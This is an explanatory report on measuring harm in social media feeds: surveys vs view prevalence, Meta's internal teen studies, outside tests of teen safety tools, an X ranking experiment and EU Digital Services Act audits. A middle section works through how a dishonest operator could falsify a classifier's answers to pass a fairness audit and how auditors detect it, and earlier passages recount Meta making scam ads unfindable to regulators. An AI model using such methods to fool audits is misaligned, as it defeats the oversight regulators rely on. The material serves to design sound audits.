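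Most of these errors affect different groups of users in similar ways, so comparisons between groups are more reliable than the rates themselves. Instagram made one such comparison by asking some of the survey's questions of both ordinary users and a holdout group that had not received its well-being teams' recent changes. Users with the changes were less likely to report disturbing violence or trouble posting, but more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. These differences remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

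Measuring such effects takes far less data with surveys than with labelled views. Instagram chose a survey sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. By the standard used earlier for A/B tests, this takes about 18,000 answers per group for an experience that 13% of people report. Detecting the same relative change in a prevalence of 0.1% would take about 2.7 million labelled views per group.

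### From shares of views to shares of people

Bejar testified at an August 2026 trial that Meta's internal studies found much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than the company acknowledged publicly, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. Meta settled the case with 52 attorneys general later that month. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) reported in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

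Part of the gap comes from the units. Prevalence is a share of views, while the survey rates are shares of people over a week in which each person has hundreds of views. If every view carries the same independent chance of showing violating content, then:

chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (1 − prevalence)^(number of views)

If the prevalence of violating content is 0.1%, someone who views 500 items a week has a 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, chance of seeing at least one violating item that week. For someone who watches 540 videos a day, as the teenager in TikTok's review did, the weekly chance would be about 98%.

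The same formula can be used to estimate prevalence from the survey results. For nearly 20% of teenagers to see unwanted nudity in a week of 500 views, only about 0.04% of views need to contain it. For 8% to see self-harm, about 0.02% is enough. Mosseri also testified that users sent most sexually explicit images in private messages, which Meta's prevalence figures leave out, so the share of nudity in the feed could have been even lower. The survey results therefore don't prove that Meta's published prevalence was wrong.

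But views by the same person are not independent. Suppose violating posts always arrive in runs of ten. At the same prevalence of 0.1%, only about 5% of users would see any in a week, but those users would each see at least ten.

An operator can use a survey to find out which situation it is in:

average violating views per affected user = views per user × prevalence ÷ share of users affected

If users view an average of 500 posts a week and 0.1% of those views are of violating posts, the average user sees half a violating post a week. If a survey finds that 10% of users saw any that week, those users saw five each on average. This estimate is valid only if the survey question and the reviewers' labels cover the same content, but users will often answer "yes" about posts that the reviewers would allow.

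### Harm that the rules permit

Survey results can't be reconciled with counts of violations when those counts leave out the harm that users report. In Instagram's survey, 68.6% of people who reported unwanted sexual advances said they happened in private messages. Many public comments would not count either. *Former Meta security expert details how executives ignored warnings* (Carter, 2023) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Meta's rules did not clearly prohibit adults from flooding a teenager's posts with kiss emojis. The Journal argued that such narrow rules helped keep measured prevalence low.

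Bejar's earlier work at Facebook suggests that a count of violations can miss many of the problems users have. By 2015, his team knew that well over 90% of the problems people reported involved content that broke no rule. In half of the experiences that teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to staff. For example, a teenager might report a photo of a party because they were the only one in the class who wasn't invited. A better classifier wouldn't help here, because removing the photo would be wrong.

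His team instead built a tool that asked teenagers what was happening, what they felt and how strongly, then offered help based on their answers. At first, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds who started the questions finished them. After the team rewrote the questions with teenagers' help and covered more kinds of problem, 82% finished. The tool helped users, and Facebook learned from it about harms that its rules didn't name, but it could reach only people who asked for help.

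### What unhappy teenagers saw on Instagram

Meta later linked survey answers to the posts the same people had seen. During the 2023–24 school year, it asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then sampled by hand what these teenagers saw over three months. Reuters disclosed the internal study in October 2025 in a report that Deccan Chronicle carried under the title *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

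The researchers looked for "eating disorder adjacent content", which included posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, explicitly judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating. Instagram bans posts that overtly promote eating disorders but allows this adjacent content. The adjacent content made up 10.5% of what was on screen for the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, and 3.3% for the others. A broader group of sensitive posts, including posts about risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering, made up 27% for the first group and 13.6% for the second.

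In 1,000 views, a teenager in the unhappier group would see 105 body-focused posts, and one in the other group would see 33. Nearly everyone in both groups must have seen some, so the share of people reached would hardly distinguish the groups. For content this common, the operator has to measure how much each person sees. If every teenager viewed the same number of posts, the 223 in the unhappier group, who were 19% of the sample, received about 43% of this content.

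Meta's existing screening tools failed to detect 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The researchers did not find this very surprising, since Meta had built the tools to catch violations and had only recently started work on a classifier for this material. At that rate, if 27% of the posts in a feed were sensitive, the tools would detect only about 0.4% of all the posts as sensitive.

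The study cannot establish whether the posts made teenagers feel worse. The researchers wrote that it was "not possible to establish the causal direction", because teenagers who already felt bad might have sought the posts out. Jenny Radesky, a professor of pediatrics who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its method robust and thought the study supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. The results fit that explanation, but the teenagers' own searches and follows could also account for most of the difference, and both explanations could be true.

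In the statement Reuters quoted, Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the research proof of the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, but he did not argue about causation. He also said that Meta had halved the age-restricted content it showed to teenagers on Instagram since July 2025. Tools that miss 98.5% of sensitive posts could not confirm that reduction, though manual review or better classifiers could.

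Meta could test whether body-focused posts make teenagers feel worse about their bodies by showing fewer of them to a random half of a new sample, then asking everyone the original question again after three months. To reliably detect a fall from 19% to 17% in the share who often felt bad about their bodies, it would need about 6,000 teenagers in each group. If the share didn't fall, the posts might be a symptom of the teenagers' unhappiness more than a cause, and Meta would do better to work on something else.

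### Using survey answers to rank posts

Pinterest uses surveys to change its feed as well as to study it. Kapil, Giemza and colleagues, who work at the company, describe how it asks users in the app to rate the visual appeal of Pins. It trains a model on these ratings to predict scores for Pins that nobody has rated. The predictions help to rank the home feed, related Pins and search results. The aim is to favour Pins that people consider good over clickbait.

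This corrects a weakness in ranking by engagement, but visual appeal is a poor guide to harm. Many users might give a high rating to a beautifully lit photo of a very thin model, even if it makes some of them unhappy. Pinterest's model is also meant to capture how users in general perceive a Pin. If 80% of people like an image and 20% feel worse after seeing it, a model trained on average ratings will recommend it to both groups.

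Bejar has proposed letting users mark any recommended post as unwanted and give a reason, such as "it makes me feel bad about myself". The ranking system could then show fewer such posts to that person without hiding them from everyone else. The operator would learn nothing this way about users who never mark a post, so it would still need to survey a random sample.

It would also need new survey answers from randomly chosen users in both groups of an A/B test to check whether the change had worked. The scores that shape a feed are a poor measure of whether the feed has improved, as in Pinterest's filter experiment.

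## Tests by outsiders

Outsiders test many of the same feeds and safety tools as operators. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) describe three obstacles: outsiders can rarely change how a platform works, they see little of the data it records, and they don't know how its parts combine to produce a feed. In rare partnerships, operators let selected academics run experiments with them.

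| Method | What outsiders get | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | The feeds of invented users | The number of real users with similar feeds |
| Scraping (copying public pages with software) | Public posts and their likes | Who saw each post, and posts that moderators had already removed |
| Donated data | The real feeds of volunteers | Everyone else's feeds, and the scores behind each post |
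| Surveys | What people remember and how they felt | A record of what the same people saw |
| Browser extensions | A feed that researchers can reorder for volunteers | What the same people see in the phone app |
| Data from the operator | Some of the operator's records | A way to check that the records are complete |
| Joint studies | Experiments inside the platform | A free choice of questions and methods |

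The first five methods don't need the operator's consent, though its terms of use may forbid some of them. They also allow random assignment, as long as people volunteer. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative ranking systems on the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of consenting users. It found significant effects on three of ten main outcomes, including polarization. On open platforms such as Bluesky, researchers can build a working feed themselves. Both approaches measure the effects of a different ranking system, which is useful for designing one but doesn't explain why Facebook or TikTok showed a particular post.

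The explanations platforms give for their recommendations may not help outside testers. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to some accounts that had never commented on anything.

### The 2025 test of Instagram's teen safety tools

In March 2025, Arturo Bejar, the former Facebook safety leader, began testing the tools that Instagram advertises as protection for teenagers. He tested them again in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. The results appeared in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report by Bejar, the researchers and several child-safety groups.

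The team started from a list of 53 announcements on Meta's website and tested 47 of the announced features. They opened accounts for teenagers with Instagram's default settings, for supervising parents, and for strangers who might target a child. For each tool, they wrote down what should trigger it. They then used Instagram normally, tried to evade the tool as a teenager might, and tried to get past it as a hostile adult might.

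They rated 30 of the 47 tools (64%) red, meaning the tool no longer existed or a tester could get round it in under three minutes. Nine (19%) were yellow because they worked only with serious limitations, and eight (17%) were green. The scale is strict, since a tool that halved the number of unwanted messages could have scored no better than yellow for reducing harm without preventing it.

Nine of the red tools never appeared during testing and had apparently been discontinued. Meta's list would have misled parents about these nine, but they provide little evidence of how well the working tools perform. Of the other 38 tools, 21 (55%) were red.

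The testers rated all eight tools for limiting sensitive content red. Instagram recommended self-harm and violent videos to the teen accounts, and pressing "not interested" made little difference. The testers sent an insult urging the recipient to commit suicide from one teen account to another, and Instagram gave no warning. In March, an adult could message a teenager who didn't follow them, four years after Meta had announced that this was no longer possible. Meta had fixed the fault by the second round of tests. The testers had no way to find out how many such messages had got through, though Meta could count them from its logs.

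Meta spokesman Andy Stone called some of the report's assessments "dangerously misleading", as Horwitz reported for Reuters that September. He said that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact. This could be true even if every rating in the report is correct, because a filter that anyone can evade in three minutes may still stop people who don't try. Fairplay states that the tests did not measure how often teenagers come to harm.

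In June 2026, researchers from the same two universities published a larger test of 86 child safety features on four platforms. A feature passed if it worked as described and a child could realistically find and use it. Only 35 passed. Of the 51 that failed, 34 were broken, eight worked but were too hard to find, and nine never appeared, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*.

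One of the nine was Instagram's prompt to reconsider a hurtful comment. In *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*, Duffy quotes Instagram's explanation that the prompt is not meant to appear when the two users follow each other. Someone with access to the code would have known this and tested the prompt with accounts that did not follow each other. The outsiders had only the public description, as do the parents who rely on the feature.

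### An independent experiment on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment on real X users without the company's help. They recruited American users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

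About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching ranking on as well as off. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
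| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All of the differences in the first column, and none in the second, were statistically significant. Neither switch significantly affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

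Gauthier and colleagues think that people who switch to the ranked feed start following conservative activists it recommends. These users keep following the accounts after they switch ranking off, so the change in their feeds persists. But people on the chronological feed had actively chosen it and may respond differently from those who accept the default. The contrast between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

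Only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed. By the standard used earlier for A/B tests, a group that small can reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points on the Trump question. Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it, so the true difference may well be less than 5.5 points. An operator could run a much larger study, and with about 238,000 answers, as many as in Instagram's 2021 survey, it could reliably detect a difference of half a point.

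The researchers also had to trust most participants' word about which feed they had used. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. X could have checked this in its logs and would also have known whether its ranking changed during those seven weeks.

### Where inside and outside results meet

Several systems now have results from both sides.

| System | Inside result | Outside result |
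|---|---|---|
| Political content on Twitter, now X | In 2020, ranking favoured the mainstream right in six of seven countries | Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one in 2023 (Gauthier and colleagues) |
| Instagram's tools for limiting sensitive content | Meta's screening tools missed 98.5% of sensitive posts in a 2023–24 study | All eight tools rated red in 2025 (Fairplay) |
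| Sensitive content in teenagers' Instagram feeds | 27% of what the unhappier teenagers saw, and 13.6% for the others | 97% of the Reels recommended to one test account |
| TikTok's safety features for teenagers | An unpublished review found them "working as intended" | Half of the 24 features failed in 2026 (Duffy) |

The results on X agree well. The test accounts that Morosini and colleagues ran in late 2024 also received more right-leaning posts in the ranked feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a common objection to test accounts, which is that a ranking system may just reflect what users have taught it to show them. Twitter's experiment and the one by Gauthier and colleagues followed real users, so the finding doesn't depend on invented behaviour. The studies used different measures in different years, and none can show whether the tilt has grown.

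The X experiment is mostly consistent with the joint study of the 2020 US election. The joint study found that switching to a chronological feed did not significantly change people's political attitudes, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect from switching ranking off. The joint study did not test switching ranking on, so it is still unknown whether that would have shifted attitudes on Facebook and Instagram, which have different users, content and owners from X.

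Meta's internal documents support the outside testers' findings about Instagram's tools. Horwitz saw internal warnings that the company had failed to maintain its automated detection of eating-disorder and self-harm content. Employees also acknowledged that Meta was slow to update a list of search terms used by potential child predators. Stone said the company had since dealt with the search-term problem. In Reuters' own test, Instagram blocked the search "skinny thighs", but searching for "skinnythighs" from a teen account brought up content promoting anorexia.

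The 97% and the 27% measure different things, so they are much closer than they look. The first figure, which the Molly Rose Foundation reported and Fairplay repeats, comes from an account for an invented 15-year-old girl and counts Reels that could be harmful when seen in large numbers. The second is an average over 223 real teenagers and all their posts, and uses Meta's own definition. One of the 223 could have had a feed like the girl's without changing the average much. Meta said it disagreed with the foundation's findings and called its method limited.

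TikTok's disagreement with its testers is harder to resolve, because the company has not published its review. A search filter can block every term on its list, as its engineers intended, and still let through a child's misspelling of one. In the 2026 test, TikTok suggested the search "how to pretend to eat your food" to a teen account. TikTok could explain the discrepancy by publishing the steps its reviewers followed and the searches they tried.

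### How operators can influence an outside test

An operator may treat test accounts differently from real users, even without meaning to. Twitch banned accounts used to audit its chat filter, and X temporarily locked some of those run by Morosini and colleagues. If bot-detection software instead quietly limited what suspicious accounts could see, the results would be more distorted, because testers would measure a feed that no ordinary user receives. Testers can check for this by comparing their accounts' feeds with feeds donated by real people who follow similar accounts.

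The operator can also change the system during a test, as Facebook did with its emergency measures in 2020. Meta's repair of the messaging fault was welcome, but it made the finding impossible to reproduce by July. Bejar and the researchers kept screen recordings of their tests for this reason.

Third, an operator can clean up the places where the tester looks. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, published in December 2025, describes internal documents about scam ads in Japan. Meta feared that the government would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. It knew that Japanese regulators were judging its efforts against scam ads by searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads on Facebook and Instagram.

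Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Eventually they found none for four days in a row. According to the documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not introduce the requirement. Meta prepared similar keyword lists for other countries.

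Stone told Reuters that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He said that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

The removals were real, but they made the searches useless for measuring how many scam ads remained. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. If staff delete those 500, the regulators see a 100% drop, while the true drop is 5%. The fall in user reports is better evidence, though reports can also fall because people stop bothering to file them. Regulators could protect their test by using new search terms each time, chosen at random from a long, secret list. Better still, they could sample ads without keywords.

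### Audits of a system that can change its answers

Theorists have worked out how much a dishonest operator could cheat on outsiders' tests. Their results describe the worst case and are not evidence that any company has cheated in these ways.

Suppose an auditor sends a classifier harmless posts in two dialects to find out whether it removes more of one than the other, and the law allows only a certain gap between the two rates. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the minimum number of answers an operator has to falsify to pass:

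answers to falsify ≥ (real gap − allowed gap) × number of posts in the smaller group

With 200 posts in each dialect, two false answers out of 400 would hide an excess of one percentage point. An audit of that size could not reliably measure one point, because chance alone would usually move the gap by more. But just 20 false answers would hide even an obvious excess of ten points.

The auditor can catch some falsified answers by including posts whose real verdict it already knows, for instance because it uploaded them earlier from an ordinary account. If the operator falsifies 20 of 400 answers at random and can't recognise the known posts, an auditor who includes five known posts has a 23% chance of catching at least one false answer, and one who includes 50 has a 92% chance.

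Auditors need a second source like this. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who sees only the answers from one official channel cannot detect any falsification that brings them within the fairness limit, because an honest operator with a fair classifier could have given the same answers.

An operator could also answer honestly and change the classifier afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that the operator has to keep its old answers, since the auditor could ask the same questions again. They prove that if the classifier is flexible enough to produce any combination of answers, no method of choosing questions limits later changes better than choosing at random. Such a classifier's answer on one post does not constrain its answer on another.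 *Fairness Auditing* (2026) similarly finds that every item left out of an audit gives the company room for later changes. Since users upload new posts constantly, an auditor cannot check them all in advance and would have to return with new questions.

### Audits that both sides run

The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues also proposes a way to make falsification harder if the operator cooperates. The two sides first agree on a large set of posts, say 2,000. The operator runs its classifier on all of them and commits to the answers so that it can't alter them later. The auditor then retrieves 400 of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides from the operator which answers the auditor chose. The auditor learns nothing about the other 1,600, which protects the operator's business secrets. Each retrieval takes a fraction of a second, even from a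 one-gigabyte database.

An operator that wants to hide the ten-point gap no longer knows which answers matter. It could be 95% sure of passing, by the paper's formula, if it falsified 310 of the 2,000 answers. Five known posts would then expose it 57% of the time instead of 23%. If it falsified only 100, the same proportion as before, it would fail the audit about half the time.

The method works poorly for small groups. In a test on hate speech data, where the smallest language group made up about 8% of the posts, the chance of catching a cheat stayed very low even with 50 known posts. The method also needs a fixed list of questions, which suits a classifier better than a feed, where each answer depends on what the user did before. An operator could apply it to a feed by saving a set of anonymised user histories and ranking the same candidate posts for each.

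Audits done with the operator's help can also protect users' privacy. An auditor might ask how many teenagers saw more than 50 self-harm videos last week. If the true number is 1,240, the operator can add a small random error, typically about ten, before answering. The result is still accurate to about 1%, but nobody can use it to work out whether a particular teenager is included. The same error would usually be larger than a count of eight, so this protection works best for questions about large groups.

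The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body, has proposed that companies use their internal methods to answer questions set by the public. For example, a parents' group could ask whether showing fewer dieting videos makes teenagers feel better, and Instagram could find out with an A/B test and a survey. The public would benefit from the company's ability to run experiments and its complete logs, but the company would still run the test and could make choices that favour itself. Outsiders could limit this by agreeing on the analysis beforehand, requiring a dated list of every other change to the feed, and asking a few hundred people in each group to donate their feeds to check whether the two groups saw different things.

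## Self-tests and audits required by law

A company can turn down GPAI's proposal, but the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms in the European Union to assess their own risks every year and pay an outside firm to audit their compliance.

### From risk assessment to audit

The strictest rules in the Act apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four articles, whose connections Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, set out, matter most for ranking and moderation:

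- Article 34 requires a platform to assess its "systemic risks" once a year. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and users' well-being. The platform has to consider how its ranking, moderation and advertising systems affect each risk.
- Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
- Article 37 requires it to pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year.
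- Article 40 requires it to give data to regulators and to researchers whom regulators have vetted.

The later duties depend on the first one, the assessment. If a platform's assessment overlooks runs of dieting videos, the company has no stated reason to act against them, and an auditor who starts from the assessment may never look for them.

Before a platform launches a new feature that is likely to have a critical impact on these risks, it must also assess that feature. TikTok did not do this in 2024 before launching a version of its app that rewarded users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, opened proceedings, and TikTok then committed to withdraw the rewards programme permanently.

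Access to data has developed more slowly. X reported no requests from regulators or vetted researchers under Article 40 between August 2024 and June 2025. A separate provision covers data that is already public, and the European Commission preliminarily found that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access to it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

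### What an auditor has to test

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), adopted in October 2023, sets out the rules for auditors. For each obligation, the auditor must reach a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" conclusion with a high but not absolute level of confidence. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

The regulation distinguishes between analysing information and running tests, which it defines as measurements, experiments or other checks. Auditors must do both when they assess a company's internal controls, meaning the processes and tests it uses to monitor its own compliance. When they assess compliance itself, they must analyse information, but they have to run tests only if they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary.

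Suppose a platform states that its software breaks up runs of sad videos. An auditor could test the internal control by checking whether staff review the software's error rate every month. The auditor could test compliance by opening accounts, lingering on sad videos and recording what the feed recommends. The regulation always requires tests of internal controls, but leaves tests of compliance largely to the auditor's judgement.

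Its introductory text goes further and recommends that audits of algorithms include tests, such as reproducing a company's accuracy figures, working in a simulated environment, or attacking the live system as an adversary would. This text helps interpret the rules but does not create duties of its own.

The company must give the auditor access to data, staff and testing environments. It must also provide its internal controls with "all present and historical measurements". It therefore has to share the results of any self-test used to monitor compliance, such as a sample of views or an A/B test of a safeguard, even if it never publishes them. If the company has never measured a risk, the auditor can criticise the gap but has no earlier figures to check.

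The company also influences the standard it has to meet, because auditors base their criteria on its benchmarks. Auditors may comment on a weak benchmark and still give a positive conclusion. For example, if a platform's benchmark for protecting children is closing the accounts of users who say they are under 13, it could meet that benchmark while recommending self-harm videos to 14-year-olds.

### What the auditors checked

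Auditors interpreted these rules very differently. The Act gives users the right to choose among a platform's ranking options, and Solarova and colleagues compared how the first published audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok checked compliance with this rule. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers the same rule in the second round of audits.

| Service and auditor | What the auditor did | What it concluded |
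|---|---|---|
| YouTube, EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | The options influenced the ranking |
| Facebook and Instagram, EY | Inspected the service to see whether users could find and change the option | The option was available and easy to reach |
| TikTok, KPMG | Looked for evidence that the options had worked throughout the year | Could not determine whether they had |
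| X, BDO | Asked staff, read documentation and inspected the "For You" and "Following" tabs | X complied |

Only EY's audit of YouTube describes checking whether changing a setting changed the feed, and the published version does not give the size of the effect. KPMG asked a harder question about TikTok, whose ranking changes constantly, and said it lacked the evidence to answer. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor acknowledged such limits, while YouTube received positive ones for claims without supporting statistics. Readers who compare only the conclusions could therefore judge a platform to be worse because its audit was more candid.

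An auditor could more directly test a non-profiling option by giving several accounts in the same place very different viewing histories, switching profiling off and comparing their feeds. If the feeds still differed in line with the accounts' histories, the switch would not be working. Repeating the test on randomly chosen days would address KPMG's problem.

The checks on users' ages were weaker still. EY stated that YouTube distinguished minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy" but published no accuracy figure. For Meta, EY accepted a user's stated age as establishing their age with reasonable certainty. Under that standard, the audit can't count it as a mistake when Meta treats a 12-year-old who claims to be 19 as an adult.

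The published reports omit confidential material, so the auditors may have done more than they describe. The samples they do describe are often small. Sekwenz and colleagues quote EY's rule of checking 25 items when there are more than 250, and at least 15 more if one is an exception. If all 25 items are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. One error among 40 gives about the same limit.

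A sample of 25 may be enough to check whether a company answers complaints properly, but it would be far too small to measure the prevalence of violating content. If 0.1% of views were of violating content, 25 random views would include none about 97.5% of the time.

### Two auditors of X

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that, for Articles 34 and 35, auditors mainly checked whether companies had documented a process and linked each risk to a countermeasure. In at least three audits, they recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, without judging whether a particular feature should have had one.

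X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to reach negative conclusions on these articles. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its ranking and moderation. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not provide it. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) quotes FTI as writing that it had "not seen evidence" of robust and effective risk assessments.

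FTI also criticised how X had assessed its policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, while FTI expected it to consider that leaving the posts up might also create a risk. X could have investigated both effects by measuring how many views such posts still received and how many they would have received without the demotion.

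FTI's audit was also incomplete. X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) states that FTI left out obligations for which it had too little evidence to give any level of assurance.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks. It said that the Commission was still investigating, that the meaning of the rules was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO for the next audit.

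BDO did not test or judge X's compliance with the main duties in Articles 34 and 35. It said that the Commission had open proceedings on these duties and that BDO could not get enough information about the reasons for the proceedings. This left ten of the 75 requirements it considered unjudged. Another 14 had not come up in practice, so BDO assessed only the processes in place for them. It reached positive conclusions on the remaining 51, some with comments. BDO labelled its overall opinion negative because of the ten unjudged requirements, and stated that the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

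BDO followed guidance from a group of large audit firms. The same guidance had also led auditors to refuse to reach a conclusion in the first round for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The firms argue that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert suggests they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

This caution is understandable but fits poorly with the regulation. Auditors must run tests where they have reasonable doubts, and outside signs of a problem count as grounds for doubt. An open investigation looks like such a sign. An auditor could run the tests, publish the results and explain that the Commission might have other evidence. This would be more useful than not testing.

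The gap also affected the obligation to protect minors. BDO concluded that X's measures were appropriate, partly because X had assessed the risks to minors in its 2023 risk assessment. BDO also checked that X removed users under 13 and restricted personalised and unsuitable advertising to minors. BDO's published procedures for this obligation do not include looking at the posts X recommends to a teenager.

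KPMG (2026), one of the auditors, reported that positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% between the first two rounds, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These shares and the share of "positive with comments" conclusions total 100% in each year, so they seem to exclude obligations that auditors declined to judge. If so, the negative share fell when BDO declined to judge obligations on which FTI had failed X, even though nobody had found an improvement.

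A company can also keep a critical auditor and reject its advice. In the 2026 round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that verification would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. FTI did not accept that reasoning.

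### Checking content as well as procedures

Sekwenz and colleagues argue that auditors should label samples of content themselves. An auditor would first choose a risk, such as illegal hate speech in one country before an election, and write a codebook that explains the relevant law and how to apply it. At least two people would label each post independently. The auditor would report how often the labelers agreed, and a team of specialists would settle their disagreements.

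Auditors can sample posts as users upload them to see what people try to publish, or after moderation to see what remains. With the company's help, they could also follow the uploaded posts through moderation to estimate recall.

Waiting too long also distorts the sample. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research in which about 2% of Twitter posts became unavailable each month. At that rate, an auditor who collected posts a year after publication would miss more than a fifth of them, probably including many that moderators had removed.

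The case for change is based on a comparison of the companies' first risk assessments and audits. Many of the risk assessments did not state a sampling method, and Meta's mentioned only "continuous testing". YouTube described random sampling without giving sample sizes. EY's audits explained how many items to check but not which systemic risk the checks addressed.

They consider Snapchat the best example because it samples public posts daily and reports a 5% margin of error. It is unclear whether this means five percentage points or 5% of the prevalence itself. Five percentage points would be far too wide for a prevalence near 0.1%, while 5% of that prevalence would require a sample of about 1.5 million random views.

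The comparison shows that companies and auditors need to explain their sampling better, but Sekwenz and colleagues did not test their own method on a platform. The method could be expensive to use. To estimate a prevalence of 0.1% to within half its value in each of the EU's 27 countries, an auditor would need about 15,400 random views per country, or 415,000 in all, and two people would have to label each one. Sampling more heavily where violations are likely, as Pinterest does, would reduce the number of views needed.

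To find harms that come from repetition, the auditor would also need samples of what individual users saw over time and would have to decide beforehand which patterns counted as harmful.

### Turning a broad risk into a test

In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) proposed a way to make that decision. They pointed out that a phrase like "negative effects on mental well-being" is too vague to test, so their method breaks it into scenarios that each specify the people affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider consequence. In one example, a young adult in a personal crisis sees too much self-harm content in a recommended feed, and the wider consequence is a rise in mental health crises.

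The method has four steps:

1. The auditors study the platform and decide whom to involve, such as engineers, lawyers, researchers and people affected by the risk.
2. They write scenarios and choose the most important ones.
3. They develop several ways to measure each scenario and select the best.
4. They analyse the results, recommend changes and write a report detailed enough for others to repeat the test.

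In the example, the auditors might define "too much" as more than 20 self-harm videos in a week. They could use the platform's logs to count how many young adults passed that limit, and use test accounts to find out how easily a new user could reach it. They could repeat both measurements the following year to see whether a safeguard had worked, or use the same definitions to compare two platforms.

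Naming the part of the platform matters because one service may contain several ranking systems. Meßmer and Degeling list six YouTube features that recommend videos, including the homepage, search and autoplay. An audit that tested only the homepage might miss a problem in Shorts.

The choice of scenarios is the method's main weakness. A company that runs the process itself could choose risks it already controls well, and even independent auditors cannot test a scenario nobody has thought of. Involving affected people should help, but somebody still has to decide whose scenarios to leave out. A scenario's wider consequence is also much harder to test than the feed, because auditors cannot establish what caused a crisis from logs alone.

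Meßmer and Degeling published their proposal before the Commission adopted its audit rules. Those rules require auditors to consider how companies tested their assumptions with the groups most affected, and to compare how companies dealt with risks before and after they introduced a safeguard. They do not require scenarios that state in advance what would count as failure.

### When the Commission rejects a self-assessment

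The Commission can judge a risk assessment itself, whatever the auditor concluded. It normally opens formal proceedings and issues preliminary findings, to which the company can reply, before deciding whether the company broke the law.

| Company | What the Commission objected to | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Inadequate assessment and mitigation of harmful "rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary findings of November 6, 2026 |
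| Meta | Inadequate assessment and mitigation of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary findings of December 3, 2026 |
| Temu | Failure to control the risk of illegal products | €200 million fine; action plan accepted in October 2026 |

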